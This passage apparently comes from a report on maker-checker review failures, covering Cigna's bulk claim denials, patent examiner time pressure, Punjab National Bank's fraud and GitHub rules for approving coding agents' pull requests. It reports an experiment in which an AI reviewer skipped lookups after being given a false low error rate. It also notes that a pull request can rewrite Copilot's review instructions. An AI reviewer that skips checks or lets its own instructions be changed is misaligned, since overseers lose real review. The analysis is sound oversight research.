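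Muney also explained that an ordinary denial passed through a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying the bill for a cheap test cost less than reviewing it. PxDx made denials cheap enough to be worth issuing. In 2014 Cigna added a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list after estimating that this would produce more than 17,800 denials and save about $2.4 million a year. That is roughly $135 per denial, so ordinary reviews would have cost more than the company saved.

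One Cigna document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no previous deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it about seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. One successful appeal does not show how often the list was wrong, and ProPublica gives no overall error rate.

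### How far the 1.2 seconds can be trusted

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reporters attributed both figures to company documents. They had seen an internal spreadsheet listing how many PxDx cases each medical director handled, and former Cigna doctors told them that the cases counted were denials. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. The article does not explain how the 1.2 seconds was calculated, or whether it includes time spent looking at a batch before signing it.

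One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Someone who did nothing else for eight hours on each of 42 working days would have had ten seconds per claim. The claims would have taken about 40 hours in all at an average of 1.2 seconds each, whereas two minutes each would have kept about 12 doctors busy full time. The exact average matters less because even ten seconds is too short to read a patient's file.

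Cigna disputes the account, mainly what the reporters thought the doctors had to read. In a public statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", that speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments. It added that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted that it had used the process both to facilitate payment and to decide whether some services were medically necessary.

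Cigna gave its fullest account of the doctors' role in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another. It said that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim, and approved the denial if they agreed. According to Cigna, they could work quickly because specialists had already built the medical evidence into the policies.

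If that is what they did, a doctor who looked at little beyond the procedure, the diagnosis and the policy was repeating a comparison the software had already made with the same material. This could catch a programming error, but not a policy that did not fit the patient or a billing clerk's wrong diagnosis code, which would look the same to the doctor and the software. A doctor could have added medical judgement about the patient, but former employees say that the process left out the records needed for it.

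Cigna's better argument is that spending a few hundred dollars to decide on a $350 test is wasteful, and that a patient who disagrees can appeal. Because the list is fixed, Cigna could also have checked it more cheaply than by reading every claim. A few doctors could have examined each entry on the list, then read the full files for a random sample of denials to see how often the rule was wrong. A coding agent does not work from a list that reviewers can approve once, but they can still check a random sample of its pull requests.

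### Where the lawsuits stand

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) narrowed the case. Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits. He also agreed with Cigna that three of the six named plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

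The judge let the other three plaintiffs pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members, and let two of them also pursue claims under California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that Cigna's own requirements called for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. The remaining dispute is therefore mainly about whether the promised review took place. Robo-signing was similarly a scandal about false oaths, even where the borrower owed the money.

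One of the three withdrew in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, the two sides asked the judge to approve a new timetable they had agreed on. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that the plaintiffs ask by 29 October 2026 to represent a wider class of patients and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses were giving depositions shared with a similar case in Connecticut. The documents and depositions may eventually show how long the doctors spent and what they saw, but no court had ruled on either question at the time of the August filing.

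### Too little time or too little reason to check

Wells Fargo and Cigna arrived at bulk signing in much the same way. Both measured output, Wells Fargo with a daily deadline and Cigna with monthly scorecards, so careful checking showed up as delay. This happened within days when Wells Fargo's staff began reading the affidavits. Muney likewise said that manually reviewing each denial would be an administrative hassle and would mean hiring many more doctors. The signers lacked the time to check, the file to check against, or both. The servicers' internal audits missed the bulk signing, and the reporting on Cigna mentions no later check except patients' appeals.

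Bulk signing is to be expected under maker-checker when the checker's target is output. Both cases are public because they became scandals, so they don't show how often output targets have this effect. They do help distinguish checkers who lack the time to review from those who lack the incentive, and the two problems need different remedies.

The signers at Wells Fargo were short of time, but at least some of them wanted to check the affidavits. Several had told managers they were uneasy about swearing to things they had not verified, and when one manager gave her staff time to read the documents, they read them. Senior managers lacked the incentive to make sure affidavits were checked, because they saw the backlog immediately, while the harm from a false affidavit came later and fell largely on courts, borrowers and HUD.

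Cigna's doctors had no time for a full review either, but giving them more would probably have changed little by itself. In the short run, a careful review could only cost Cigna money, because it had to pay for the doctor's extra time and, if the doctor disagreed with the software, for the claim as well. The benefits of accuracy, such as fewer appeals and lawsuits, were distant and uncertain. ProPublica does not report whether the scorecards affected the doctors' pay or careers, so it is unclear how strongly each doctor felt this pressure.

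A software team that wants better reviews of its agents' pull requests needs to know whether its reviewers lack time or lack a reason to look for faults. If they lack time, the team can add reviewers or have the agents submit less. Patent examiners approve more applications when they have less time per case, which suggests that this would matter. If the team judges reviewers by how many pull requests they clear, they are likely to spend an extra hour clearing more of them. The team would then have to start giving credit for faults found, or at least stop treating a returned pull request as lost output.

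### What an auditor asks for besides a signature

Many of the controls that financial auditors test are management review controls, in which a manager looks over figures that others have prepared and follows up anything unexpected. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the US, has issued guidance on testing these controls. In an alert on that guidance, the Center for Audit Quality (2019), an organisation for the audit profession, says that verifying a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control is effective. Asking management is not sufficient either. At Wells Fargo, according to the signers, management knew that nobody was reading the affidavits.

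Auditors look at how the reviewer identified, investigated and resolved significant differences from what they expected. They also consider the reviewer's competence and authority, the information used and how often the control operates. Wells Fargo's signers would have failed on almost all of these points except frequency. Cigna's medical directors were qualified doctors, but they would have been weak on the information they used, and there was no sign that they had investigated a case.

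A merge approval normally records who approved the pull request, when, and which version of the code. The table applies the auditor's questions to an approval with no comment.

| What an auditor wants to know | What a silent approval records | What would answer the question |
|---|---|---|
| Was the reviewer competent and free to refuse? | An account name | Experience with this part of the code, and earlier changes the reviewer sent back |
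| What information did the reviewer use? | The version approved, but not what the reviewer read | A note of the original task and of any evidence the agent did not write |
| What result did the reviewer expect? | Nothing | A result worked out before reading the agent's description |
| What happened when something differed? | Nothing | The reviewer's question, the correction and a second test |
| How often does the control operate? | One approval for each merged change | The log already answers this |

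The missing evidence need not take long to write. Suppose an invoice in the online shop example has three items that each carry 33.4 cents of tax. The shop rounds only the total, which makes the tax $1.00, but the agent's code rounds each line and gets $0.99. A reviewer could note the expected $1.00, run the new code, see the difference and send the change back. Two lines in the pull request would then be enough for an auditor to see what the reviewer expected, where the expectation came from and what the reviewer did about the difference.

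Requiring a comment on every approval would not have the same effect. Citibank's approver left a comment, but it showed only that he shared the maker's mistake. If a team starts counting comments, reviewers can produce them as easily as approvals.

Timing is mainly useful for showing that a review did not happen. If someone opens a 900-line change and approves it 20 seconds later, they have not read it. A three-hour gap is much weaker evidence that they have, because they may have spent that time at lunch and in a meeting.

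### Why refusals cannot settle it

A reviewer's rejection rate is not enough to judge the reviewer by. If *p* is again the error rate and *m* the miss rate, a reviewer who never rejects sound work rejects *p* × (1 − *m*) of all changes, and two very different situations can produce the same rate (the numbers are again only illustrative).

| | Good agent, careful reviewer | Weaker agent, near rubber stamp |
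|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes (*p*) | 0.2% | 2% |
| Faults missed (*m*) | 10% | 91% |
| Refusals per 10,000 changes | 18 | 18 |
| Escaped defects per 10,000 changes | 2 | 182 |

The approval log looks the same in both columns, although 91 times as many faults get through in the second. A manager who sees few refusals can conclude that the agent is excellent, just as a servicer could reason that nearly all its borrowers really were in default. The team needs a separate measurement of *p* or *m* to tell the two situations apart.

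One way to get it is to redo some of the reviews, as the bank regulators did when they compared the amounts in affidavits with the servicers' records. A software team could ask an experienced engineer to check a random sample of merged changes against the original tasks, without seeing the first reviewer's conclusions. The sample would have to be fairly large. Among 500 merged changes, an engineer who caught everything would find about nine faults in the second situation and most likely none in the first, but a sample of 50 could easily contain no faults in either.

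Planting faults takes far fewer changes, because each planted fault tests the reviewer. Of 20 planted faults, the careful reviewer would catch about 18, and the one who approves almost everything would catch about two. The team would have to keep the planted changes out of the live system and make them resemble the agent's real mistakes, including misunderstandings of the task. If it planted only obvious slips, a reviewer would score well by reading the code without ever reading the original request.

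## Patent examiners: less time per case, more approvals

Wells Fargo's signers had seconds for each affidavit, so their case is weak evidence about ordinary checkers who have hours for each item and then lose some of them. US patent examiners provide better evidence, because the US Patent and Trademark Office sets how many hours an examiner should spend on an application and reduces that number when the examiner moves up a pay grade. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) used these reductions to estimate how review time affects approvals.

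### Fewer hours after each promotion

In maker-checker terms, the applicant is the maker and the examiner is the checker. The examiner searches for prior art, meaning earlier patents and publications, and compares it with the application's claims, which define what the patent would cover. A claim fails if a single earlier document already covers it, or if it would have been obvious to someone skilled in the field. Obviousness takes the longest to show because the examiner usually has to find several documents and explain why combining them would have been obvious.

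Examiners spend an average of about 19 hours on an application, including correspondence with the applicant. The law presumes that an application is sound, so an examiner who cannot state a reason to reject it has to grant the patent. Examiners who are short of time should therefore approve more applications, rather than both wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting more of them. Code review has a similar bias, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong will usually approve.

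Comparing busy and idle checkers could easily mislead, because a manager may give the busiest checker the easiest items, or a checker may get through more work because they approve readily. Lemley and Sampat (2012) faced a similar problem in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*. Among 10,000 applications from January 2001, they found that more experienced examiners cited less prior art and granted more patents. But experienced examiners also tended to have higher grades and fewer hours per application, and those who stayed at the office may have been more lenient from the start.

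Frakes and Wasserman instead followed about 9,000 examiners through their careers, using 1.4 million applications that reached a final decision by July 2012. They compared each examiner with the same person at other grades, which removes any lasting difference in leniency between examiners. Supervisors generally assign applications at random among examiners in the same field, so a promotion should not bring easier cases. Frakes and Wasserman tested this with two applicant characteristics that an examiner cannot influence. Neither the share of applicants that were large organisations nor the share that had already applied in Europe or Japan changed much with promotion.

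Examiners also reached each grade after different numbers of years, which made it possible to separate the effects of promotion from those of experience. The study was still not a randomised experiment, because the patent office decided whom to promote and when.

### More grants and thinner searches

The table gives the hours for applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the rise in grant rates across all fields. Over the whole period, examiners granted 68% of applications.

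| Pay grade | Hours per AI application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (points) | Rise after adjusting for years of experience (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

The grant rate jumped at each promotion and eventually fell while the examiner stayed at the same grade. By the ninth year at GS-14, it was more than five percentage points lower than on arrival. Examiners' pay kept rising during those years, so higher pay does not explain the jumps. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learned to build better rejections, and that each promotion then took away some of the time they needed for this.

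Examiners also seem to have searched less thoroughly as they were promoted. A granted patent lists the prior art that the applicant and the examiner each supplied. The examiner's share averaged 55% and fell by 5.1 points between GS-7 and GS-14, though by only 2.0 points after adjusting for experience. This is a crude measure of effort, and it leaves out rejected applications. Better evidence is that obviousness made up a smaller share of examiners' rejections after promotion, while rejections on grounds that take less time levelled off.

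The researchers tested whether the extra patents were weaker by looking at about 172,000 US patents whose applicants had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Both foreign offices approved 44% of these inventions. The figure was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by GS-14 examiners than for those granted by GS-7 examiners. If the average falls when examiners grant more patents, the extra ones must be weaker than average. That does not make them invalid, and a foreign decision is an imperfect guide to what a US examiner with more time would have decided.

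### Less supervision and more negotiation

Promotion can also remove a second checker. Up to GS-13, a senior examiner must sign off on an examiner's work. Examiners then earn the right to sign first decisions alone, and at GS-14 they sign everything alone. Some of the increase in grants could come from this loss of supervision. But 14.8 of the 18.6 points of increase, or 6.6 of 10.3 after adjusting for experience, came by GS-13, before the formal rules changed. Supervisors may have relaxed their checks informally before then. Frakes and Wasserman reply that looser supervision would not clearly reduce obviousness rejections in particular, or explain why grant rates later fell within a grade.

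A more serious objection comes from Wilson-deGrazia, who wrote the doctoral thesis *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics* (2019) largely while working at the Patent Office. One chapter, written with Nicholas Pairolero and Mike Teodorescu, argues that experienced examiners increasingly negotiate changes to the claims before their first formal decision, and that the application then passes in the first round. Earlier researchers had counted these approvals as rubber stamps, although the examiner had found a problem and the applicant had agreed to fix it. The three published the argument as *Examination incentives, learning, and patent office outcomes* (2021).

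The chapter covers 4.64 million applications. Among new applications handled within three years of a promotion, GS-14 examiners were 3.3 percentage points more likely than GS-9 examiners to approve in the first round. Without negotiated approvals, the gap with GS-9 shrank to 2.0 points for GS-14 examiners and disappeared for those at GS-11 to GS-13. Claims narrowed about as much through negotiation as after one formal rejection.

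This is good evidence against treating a quick approval as careless. It bears less directly on the 2017 study, which counted final decisions. Negotiation could still explain part of the rise in that study, if some applicants who would have given up after a formal rejection accepted a narrower claim instead, but it does not readily explain why the extra patents did worse abroad. Even if the true effect is somewhat smaller than the original estimate, the evidence that less time per case leads to more approvals is still fairly strong.

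Examiners still describe the same pressure. In GAO (2025) focus groups with nearly 50 examiners, participants said they put the number of applications they finish ahead of the quality of their reviews, as examiners had also reported in 2016. Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Focuses on Backlog as GAO Flags Quality Issues* (2025) reports a backlog of more than 830,000 applications.

### Why doubling the volume more than doubles the misses

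A simple model from search theory shows how quickly misses can grow as time runs short. If an item contains a fault, the chance that a checker finds it within *V* minutes is

1 − exp(−*V*/*k*)

where *k* is the mean time needed to find it. The formula describes someone who keeps looking steadily with no better idea of where the fault is. The first *k* minutes find 63% of faults and the next *k* minutes only another 23%. The mathematician Bernard Koopman set out this law in a 1946 report for the US Navy, and Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applied it to people checking AI drafts.

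As an illustration, suppose a reviewer has 240 minutes a day and divides them equally among the items, 5% of items are faulty, and *k* is 10 minutes.

| Items per day | Minutes per item | Faulty items per day | Share of faults missed | Escaped defects per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | 0.6 | 14% | 0.08 |
| 24 | 10 | 1.2 | 37% | 0.44 |
| 48 | 5 | 2.4 | 61% | 1.46 |

Doubling the volume from 12 to 24 items multiplies the escaped defects by 5.4, and doubling it again multiplies them by 3.3. Each doubling brings twice as many faults and halves the time available to find each one. In this model, halving the time replaces the miss rate with its square root, so the rate rises from 0.14 to 0.37 and then to 0.61. The proportional increase in escaped defects is therefore largest for careful reviewers. For a reviewer who already misses nearly everything, doubling the volume only about doubles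 the escaped defects.

To keep escaped defects at 0.08 a day with 48 items, reviewers would need about 34 minutes per item, or 27 hours a day in total. That is nearly seven times the original four hours, for four times as many items. A maker with a lower error rate helps, but not necessarily enough. If the error rate halves while volume doubles from 12 to 24 items a day, 0.22 defects still escape each day, almost three times as many as before.

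The patent study's results are consistent with the direction of this model but do not test the shape of the curve, because nobody knows how many flawed applications each examiner missed. The formula also applies only to faults that a checker could find by looking longer, and another hour with the same screen would probably not have helped Citibank's approvers.

### When checking costs more than it saves

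The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that longer patent examinations might not be worth the cost, because few patents end up in court, and judges can throw out the bad ones that do. Wasserman and Frakes (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, reached the opposite conclusion. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, they estimated that doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in legal and application costs. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports an objection that the procedures for challenging patents are rigged against their owners, so no affordable examination could make a patent safe. If so, the savings would be smaller.

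The same trade-off applies to a single item. In Lijo's model, an escaped fault costs *c* minutes to deal with later, and a fault the checker finds costs *R* minutes to repair. If the maker errs in a share *p* of items, the first minute of checking has a chance of about *p*/*k* of finding a fault, and each find saves *c* − *R* minutes. Checking therefore pays only if the error rate is above

*k* / (*c* − *R*)

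With *k* = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600 (an escaped fault takes ten hours to sort out), the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the maker errs less often than that, checking takes more time than it saves.

Above the threshold, checking is worth continuing until the chance that the item still has an undetected fault falls to 0.85%. After that, another minute costs more than it saves. The starting error rate affects how long it takes to reach 0.85%, but not the stopping point itself.

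| Maker's error rate | Best checking time | Items that go out faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

A well-calibrated checker, who knows the maker's true error rate, thus lets faults through at a constant rate however good the maker is, until the maker is good enough that checking isn't worthwhile. Cutting the maker's error rate from 10% to 1% saves 11.5 minutes per item but leaves just as many faults in the output. Lijo credits the mathematics to Koopman, who showed in 1957 that the best search leaves the same chance of a miss in every place worth searching. A team could let fewer faults through from a maker still above the threshold by making faults easier to find, which reduces *k* and so lowers the threshold.

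In the earlier example, spending 20 minutes per item makes sense under the formula if missing a defect loses the team about 25 more hours than catching it. Ten minutes makes sense if the difference is about nine hours, and five minutes if it is about five and a half. A team that doubles its volume without adding review time halves the time per item, so it is acting as if a missed defect now loses it fewer hours.

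A reviewer who does not bear the consequences of a mistake will also stop checking too early. If the company loses 600 minutes to an escaped fault but the reviewer counts only 60 of them, the reviewer's threshold rises from 0.85% to 10%. Checking a maker who errs in 5% of items is then not worth the reviewer's time. Wells Fargo's managers and Cigna were in a similar position.

The constant escape rate also depends on each item having at most one fault that matters, repairs introducing no new ones, and the checker deciding in advance how long to look. If the checker instead stops at the first fault found, the escape rate falls slightly as the maker gets worse, from 0.84% at an error rate of 2% to 0.60% at 30%. The rate is also not constant with other detection curves, or when the checker cannot choose how long to spend, as with an examiner on a quota or a reviewer with a long queue.

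### The cost of trusting the maker too much

Few reviewers know an agent's true error rate, and one who has approved months of sound changes may come to underestimate it. Suppose the agent errs in 10% of items but the reviewer believes it errs in 1%. With the same costs as before, the reviewer spends 0.8 minutes on each item instead of 12.3, and 8.5% of items go out faulty instead of 0.85%. The reviewer sees the saving of 11.5 minutes per item immediately, but the extra faults later take up an average of 45 minutes per item, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes per item.

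In general, believing that the maker errs *f* times less often than it does costs

*k*(*f* − 1 − ln *f*)

minutes per item, provided the error rate is high enough that even the trusting checker does some checking. Too little trust is much cheaper. Overestimating the error rate tenfold costs only 7 minutes per item, because the checker wastes some time but lets fewer faults through. A reviewer who is unsure how good an agent is should therefore lean towards checking more, especially as it can take hundreds of audited items to establish that an error rate is below the threshold.

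The prediction that over-trust makes checking faster and worse holds for any detection curve. Lijo tested it with an AI reviewer, not people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs drafted by a smaller model, some with a planted wrong figure, and could look up nine figures in the companies' filings. Under the instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours.

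In one test, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When the instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When they gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the 40 briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated track record as unverified hardly helped, because it often acknowledged that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing.

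In a separate test with error rates from 2% upwards, the reviewer looked up either all nine figures or none in 96% of reviews, rather than adjusting its effort gradually as the model predicts. Human reviewers, who are seldom told the exact price of a mistake, may behave differently. The experiment also could not show whether errors escape at a constant rate, because the reviewer caught every planted error when it looked up all nine figures.

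## GitHub's rules on who may approve an agent's change

Lijo's AI reviewer checked only test briefs, but since September 2026 GitHub's AI product, Copilot, has been able to give the approval that a real pull request needs before it merges. Copilot also works as a coding agent, so it can be the maker of one change and the checker of the next. GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's software projects, has therefore had to decide who counts as the maker of an agent's change and who is independent enough to check it.

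### Two makers of one change

When a developer describes a task and an agent writes the code, the agent does the work of the clerk who keys in a payment. But any mistake or dishonest purpose in the developer's request carries over into the code, so it is safest to treat the developer and the agent as makers and to look for a checker independent of both.

GitHub's rules largely follow the maker-checker principle. A project can require a number of approvals before a change merges, and the author of a pull request cannot approve it. In 2025, while Copilot's coding agent was in public preview, GitHub extended this ban to the developer who had assigned the task to Copilot. According to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, if a project required approvals, someone other than that developer had to approve the pull request.

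GitHub later loosened the rule slightly. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the requester's approval of a Copilot pull request does not count towards the required number of approvals, and another reviewer must approve it. The effect on merging is the same, but the record is better because the requester can confirm that the change does what they asked without their approval being mistaken for an independent check. The older ban still appears in *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, so GitHub's documentation is inconsistent.

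GitHub also gives the requester a share of the credit. Since June 2026, a project's automatic release notes have listed a Copilot pull request under the requester's name "with" Copilot, instead of under Copilot's name alone (GitHub, *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests*, 2026). Many engineers would also hold the requester accountable. Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Asked who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48% chose the requester and only 14% chose the person who approved the change.

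### When Copilot's approval counts

Copilot's reviews of pull requests were only advisory until 1 September 2026, when GitHub began to let administrators count its approval towards the required number of approvals. The feature is in public preview and off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. Administrators can control it for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single project, and can limit it to certain file paths. The online shop could, for example, let Copilot approve changes to its help pages but not to the code that calculates tax. Copilot's approval lapses if anyone adds new code afterwards.

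According to GitHub's documentation, once an administrator turns the feature on, Copilot's approval satisfies the rule "the same way a teammate's approval would". A project that requires one approval can then merge a change that no second person has seen. Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, an article for German software teams, treats this as a question about the four-eyes principle. Cornelißen thinks GitHub built the feature better than the headline suggests, but advises teams to talk to someone outside the development team before enabling it. This is sensible advice for any company whose auditors expect a second person to approve code changes. GitHub also tells users to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review.

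GitHub does not say in its documents whether Copilot's approval can count on a pull request that Copilot wrote. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests, which might rule this out. But Copilot's reviewer has its own account name, and GitHub does not say whether it treats the reviewer and the coding agent as one author. GitHub (2026) announced in late August that Copilot could give full reviews to its own agent's pull requests, which had previously received only limited reviews. Within days, GitHub made its announcement about approvals and mentioned no exception for the agent's pull requests.

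If the approval does count, Copilot can, oddly, supply the required approval for code it wrote, but the requester cannot, even after reading every line. None of the settings GitHub lists excludes changes based on who wrote them. A team that wants to be sure of a human check could require two approvals, since the requester's does not count and Copilot presumably supplies only one.

Copilot's review may also not be independent of the change it is reviewing. Projects can give Copilot written instructions on what to look for, and Copilot reads them from the branch that contains the proposed changes. GitHub explains that this lets developers test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets a pull request change the instructions for its own review. An agent might do this unintentionally, for example by dropping a line about rounding while tidying the file. Administrators could probably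 prevent this by keeping the instruction files off the list of paths Copilot may approve.

### Four awkward cases

Some coding agents open pull requests under the developer's own account and leave only a marker in the text, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. GitHub then records the developer as the author and correctly prevents them from approving the change. Agents with their own accounts are harder to deal with. GitHub's rule about requesters covers Copilot, but its guidance does not cover pull requests opened by another company's agent. If the requester's approval counts on those, one person can both request and approve a change, like the wire clerk with two user IDs.

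An auditor may also struggle to tell which changes came from agents. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) started with about 4.6 million pull requests that seemed to come from agents. They set aside 38%, nearly always because the only evidence was the branch name, which users can choose.

A colleague might also use an agent to do the review. Suppose Ana's agent writes a change, and Ben has his own agent review it before he approves it under his own name. This still gives the company some protection against fraud, because Ana does not control Ben's account. The protection against mistakes depends on how Ben uses his agent. If he works out a correct invoice himself and uses the agent to look for other problems, he is probably a better checker than he would be alone. If he only passes on the agent's verdict, no human has checked Ana's change, and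 both agents may run on the same model. The log is the same whether he does his own check or only passes on the verdict.

In the third case, the requester rewrites half of the agent's change. GitHub allows this but still does not count the requester's approval, so the rule works. GitHub's guidance on Copilot mentions only the requester, so it does not make clear what happens if another colleague rewrites half of the change and then approves it. That colleague would be checking Copilot's half independently but approving their own work in the other half. The strictest setting in the old FedLine software barred anyone who had entered or updated a payment from verifying it.

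GitHub lets owners and administrators merge without an approving review, so the rule does not stop the owner of a one-person project, who has nobody else to ask. An approval from Copilot can add a second look, though not by another person. COSO's answer for small organisations is a substitute control, which fits this case well. The owner could use AI review before merging and occasionally ask an outsider to look over the riskier changes.

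Larger teams can accidentally let a change through with only one person involved. *Claude Approvals*, from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, describes a tool in public beta that lets a team set how many people must approve a change on GitHub. The author can be one of them, so if the team requires one person, nobody else has to look. If it requires none, a change written by a bot can merge without a person seeing it. Anthropic also warns that Claude can approve an unreviewed change unless the team makes Claude's approval depend on a review.

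### Punjab National Bank: shared passwords and a missing link

An approval rule enforced through user accounts protects a company only if different people control those accounts. On 14 February 2018 Punjab National Bank, India's second-largest state-owned lender, disclosed a $1.77 billion fraud at a single Mumbai branch (Narayan, 2018, *The Punjab National Bank Fraud in India*). Investigators alleged that staff had issued unauthorised guarantees, called letters of undertaking, for companies linked to the jeweller Nirav Modi. The guarantees allowed the companies to borrow from overseas branches of other Indian banks. The branch sent the guarantees through SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to send each other payment instructions and guarantees.

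The bank's procedure looked like Citibank's. Every SWIFT entry should have involved a maker, a checker and an authoriser, according to Firstpost, and no single person could authorise a letter of undertaking. But Gokulnath Shetty, a former deputy manager at the branch, told investigators he had obtained, without permission, the "Level-5" password for authorising guarantees. He said he had shared it with others, including employees and directors of Modi's company, according to Oman Observer's *Officials illegally accessed Level-5 SWIFT password, shared with firm* (2018). If this is true, the people who wanted the guarantees had a password that only someone independent of them should have held.

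Astro Awani reported that a senior executive at the bank admitted that sharing passwords was not best practice, but said that staff in busy branches took shortcuts and did each other's work. Shetty had also stayed at the branch from 2010 to 2017, although the bank normally rotated its staff. At the time of that report, he was in custody and had not publicly responded to the allegations.

Shared passwords made it possible to send the guarantees, but the fraud stayed hidden mainly because the bank had not linked SWIFT to its core banking system, the ledger that records its transactions. Someone had to enter each guarantee in the ledger by hand. According to a police charge sheet summarised by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), bank staff did not enter the fake ones, which concealed the fraud.

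A well-run bank routinely matches the sums it sends through SWIFT against its ledger, but nobody at Punjab National Bank did, according to Open's *The Great Indian Bank Robbery*. The comparison would have shown guarantees with no matching ledger entries, regardless of who had typed the passwords. The bank used 18 audit firms in seven years, and none of the audits in its annual reports from 2011 to 2017 raised an alarm, Onmanorama (2018) reports. India's central bank had not required state-owned banks to link SWIFT to their ledgers. After the fraud was disclosed, the government told them to link the systems and rotate their staff, according to Jha's *Govt tells PSBs to integrate banking systems, rotate staff as a policy*.

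A software team has the same weakness if one developer can use both the agent's account and a reviewer's, or can merge as an administrator without approval. Someone who cannot merge code should compare the running code with the list of approved changes, which is the equivalent of matching SWIFT to the ledger. This would find code that had bypassed approval, but not faulty code with a valid approval, which is the greater worry when the checker is an AI system.

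### Copilot reviewing Copilot

AI products often review code that they wrote. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, of which about 249,000 had at least one AI review. In about 208,000 of these, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. Of Copilot's pull requests that had any AI review, Copilot itself reviewed 95.7%. The researchers counted only AI reviews, so people may have reviewed some of these pull requests too.

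In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells a separate reviewer and would benefit if readers found this figure alarming. In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, so agents are often not the only reviewers. Also, 74% said that a person always or usually verifies the problems an AI reviewer flags. This check removes false alarms but does not catch faults that the AI reviewer missed.

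The GitHub data show no sign that models are lenient towards their own work. Three of the four products that both wrote and reviewed code left 58–65% more comments per pull request, on average, when reviewing their own changes. The difference came mostly from a small number of heavily commented changes, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb call the effects small or negligible. They did not measure how many faults the reviewers missed, and a reviewer can leave many comments about style but still miss a serious bug.

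Shared mistakes are the better-documented problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. A team that chooses the most accurate model available as its checker may therefore get one whose remaining mistakes resemble the maker's.

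Choosing a model from another company may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged other models' answers, judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors. Some of these may not have been real errors, because the human raters who supplied the correct answers sometimes disagreed. None of the three studies tested code review, so they show that the problem is likely there but not how large it is.

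GitHub has more direct evidence from a test on 219 proposed changes from open-source projects (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*). With a budget of $3 per review, the best setup using one model caught 61.3% of critical bugs. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which come from different companies, together caught 66.2%, so they missed about an eighth fewer bugs.

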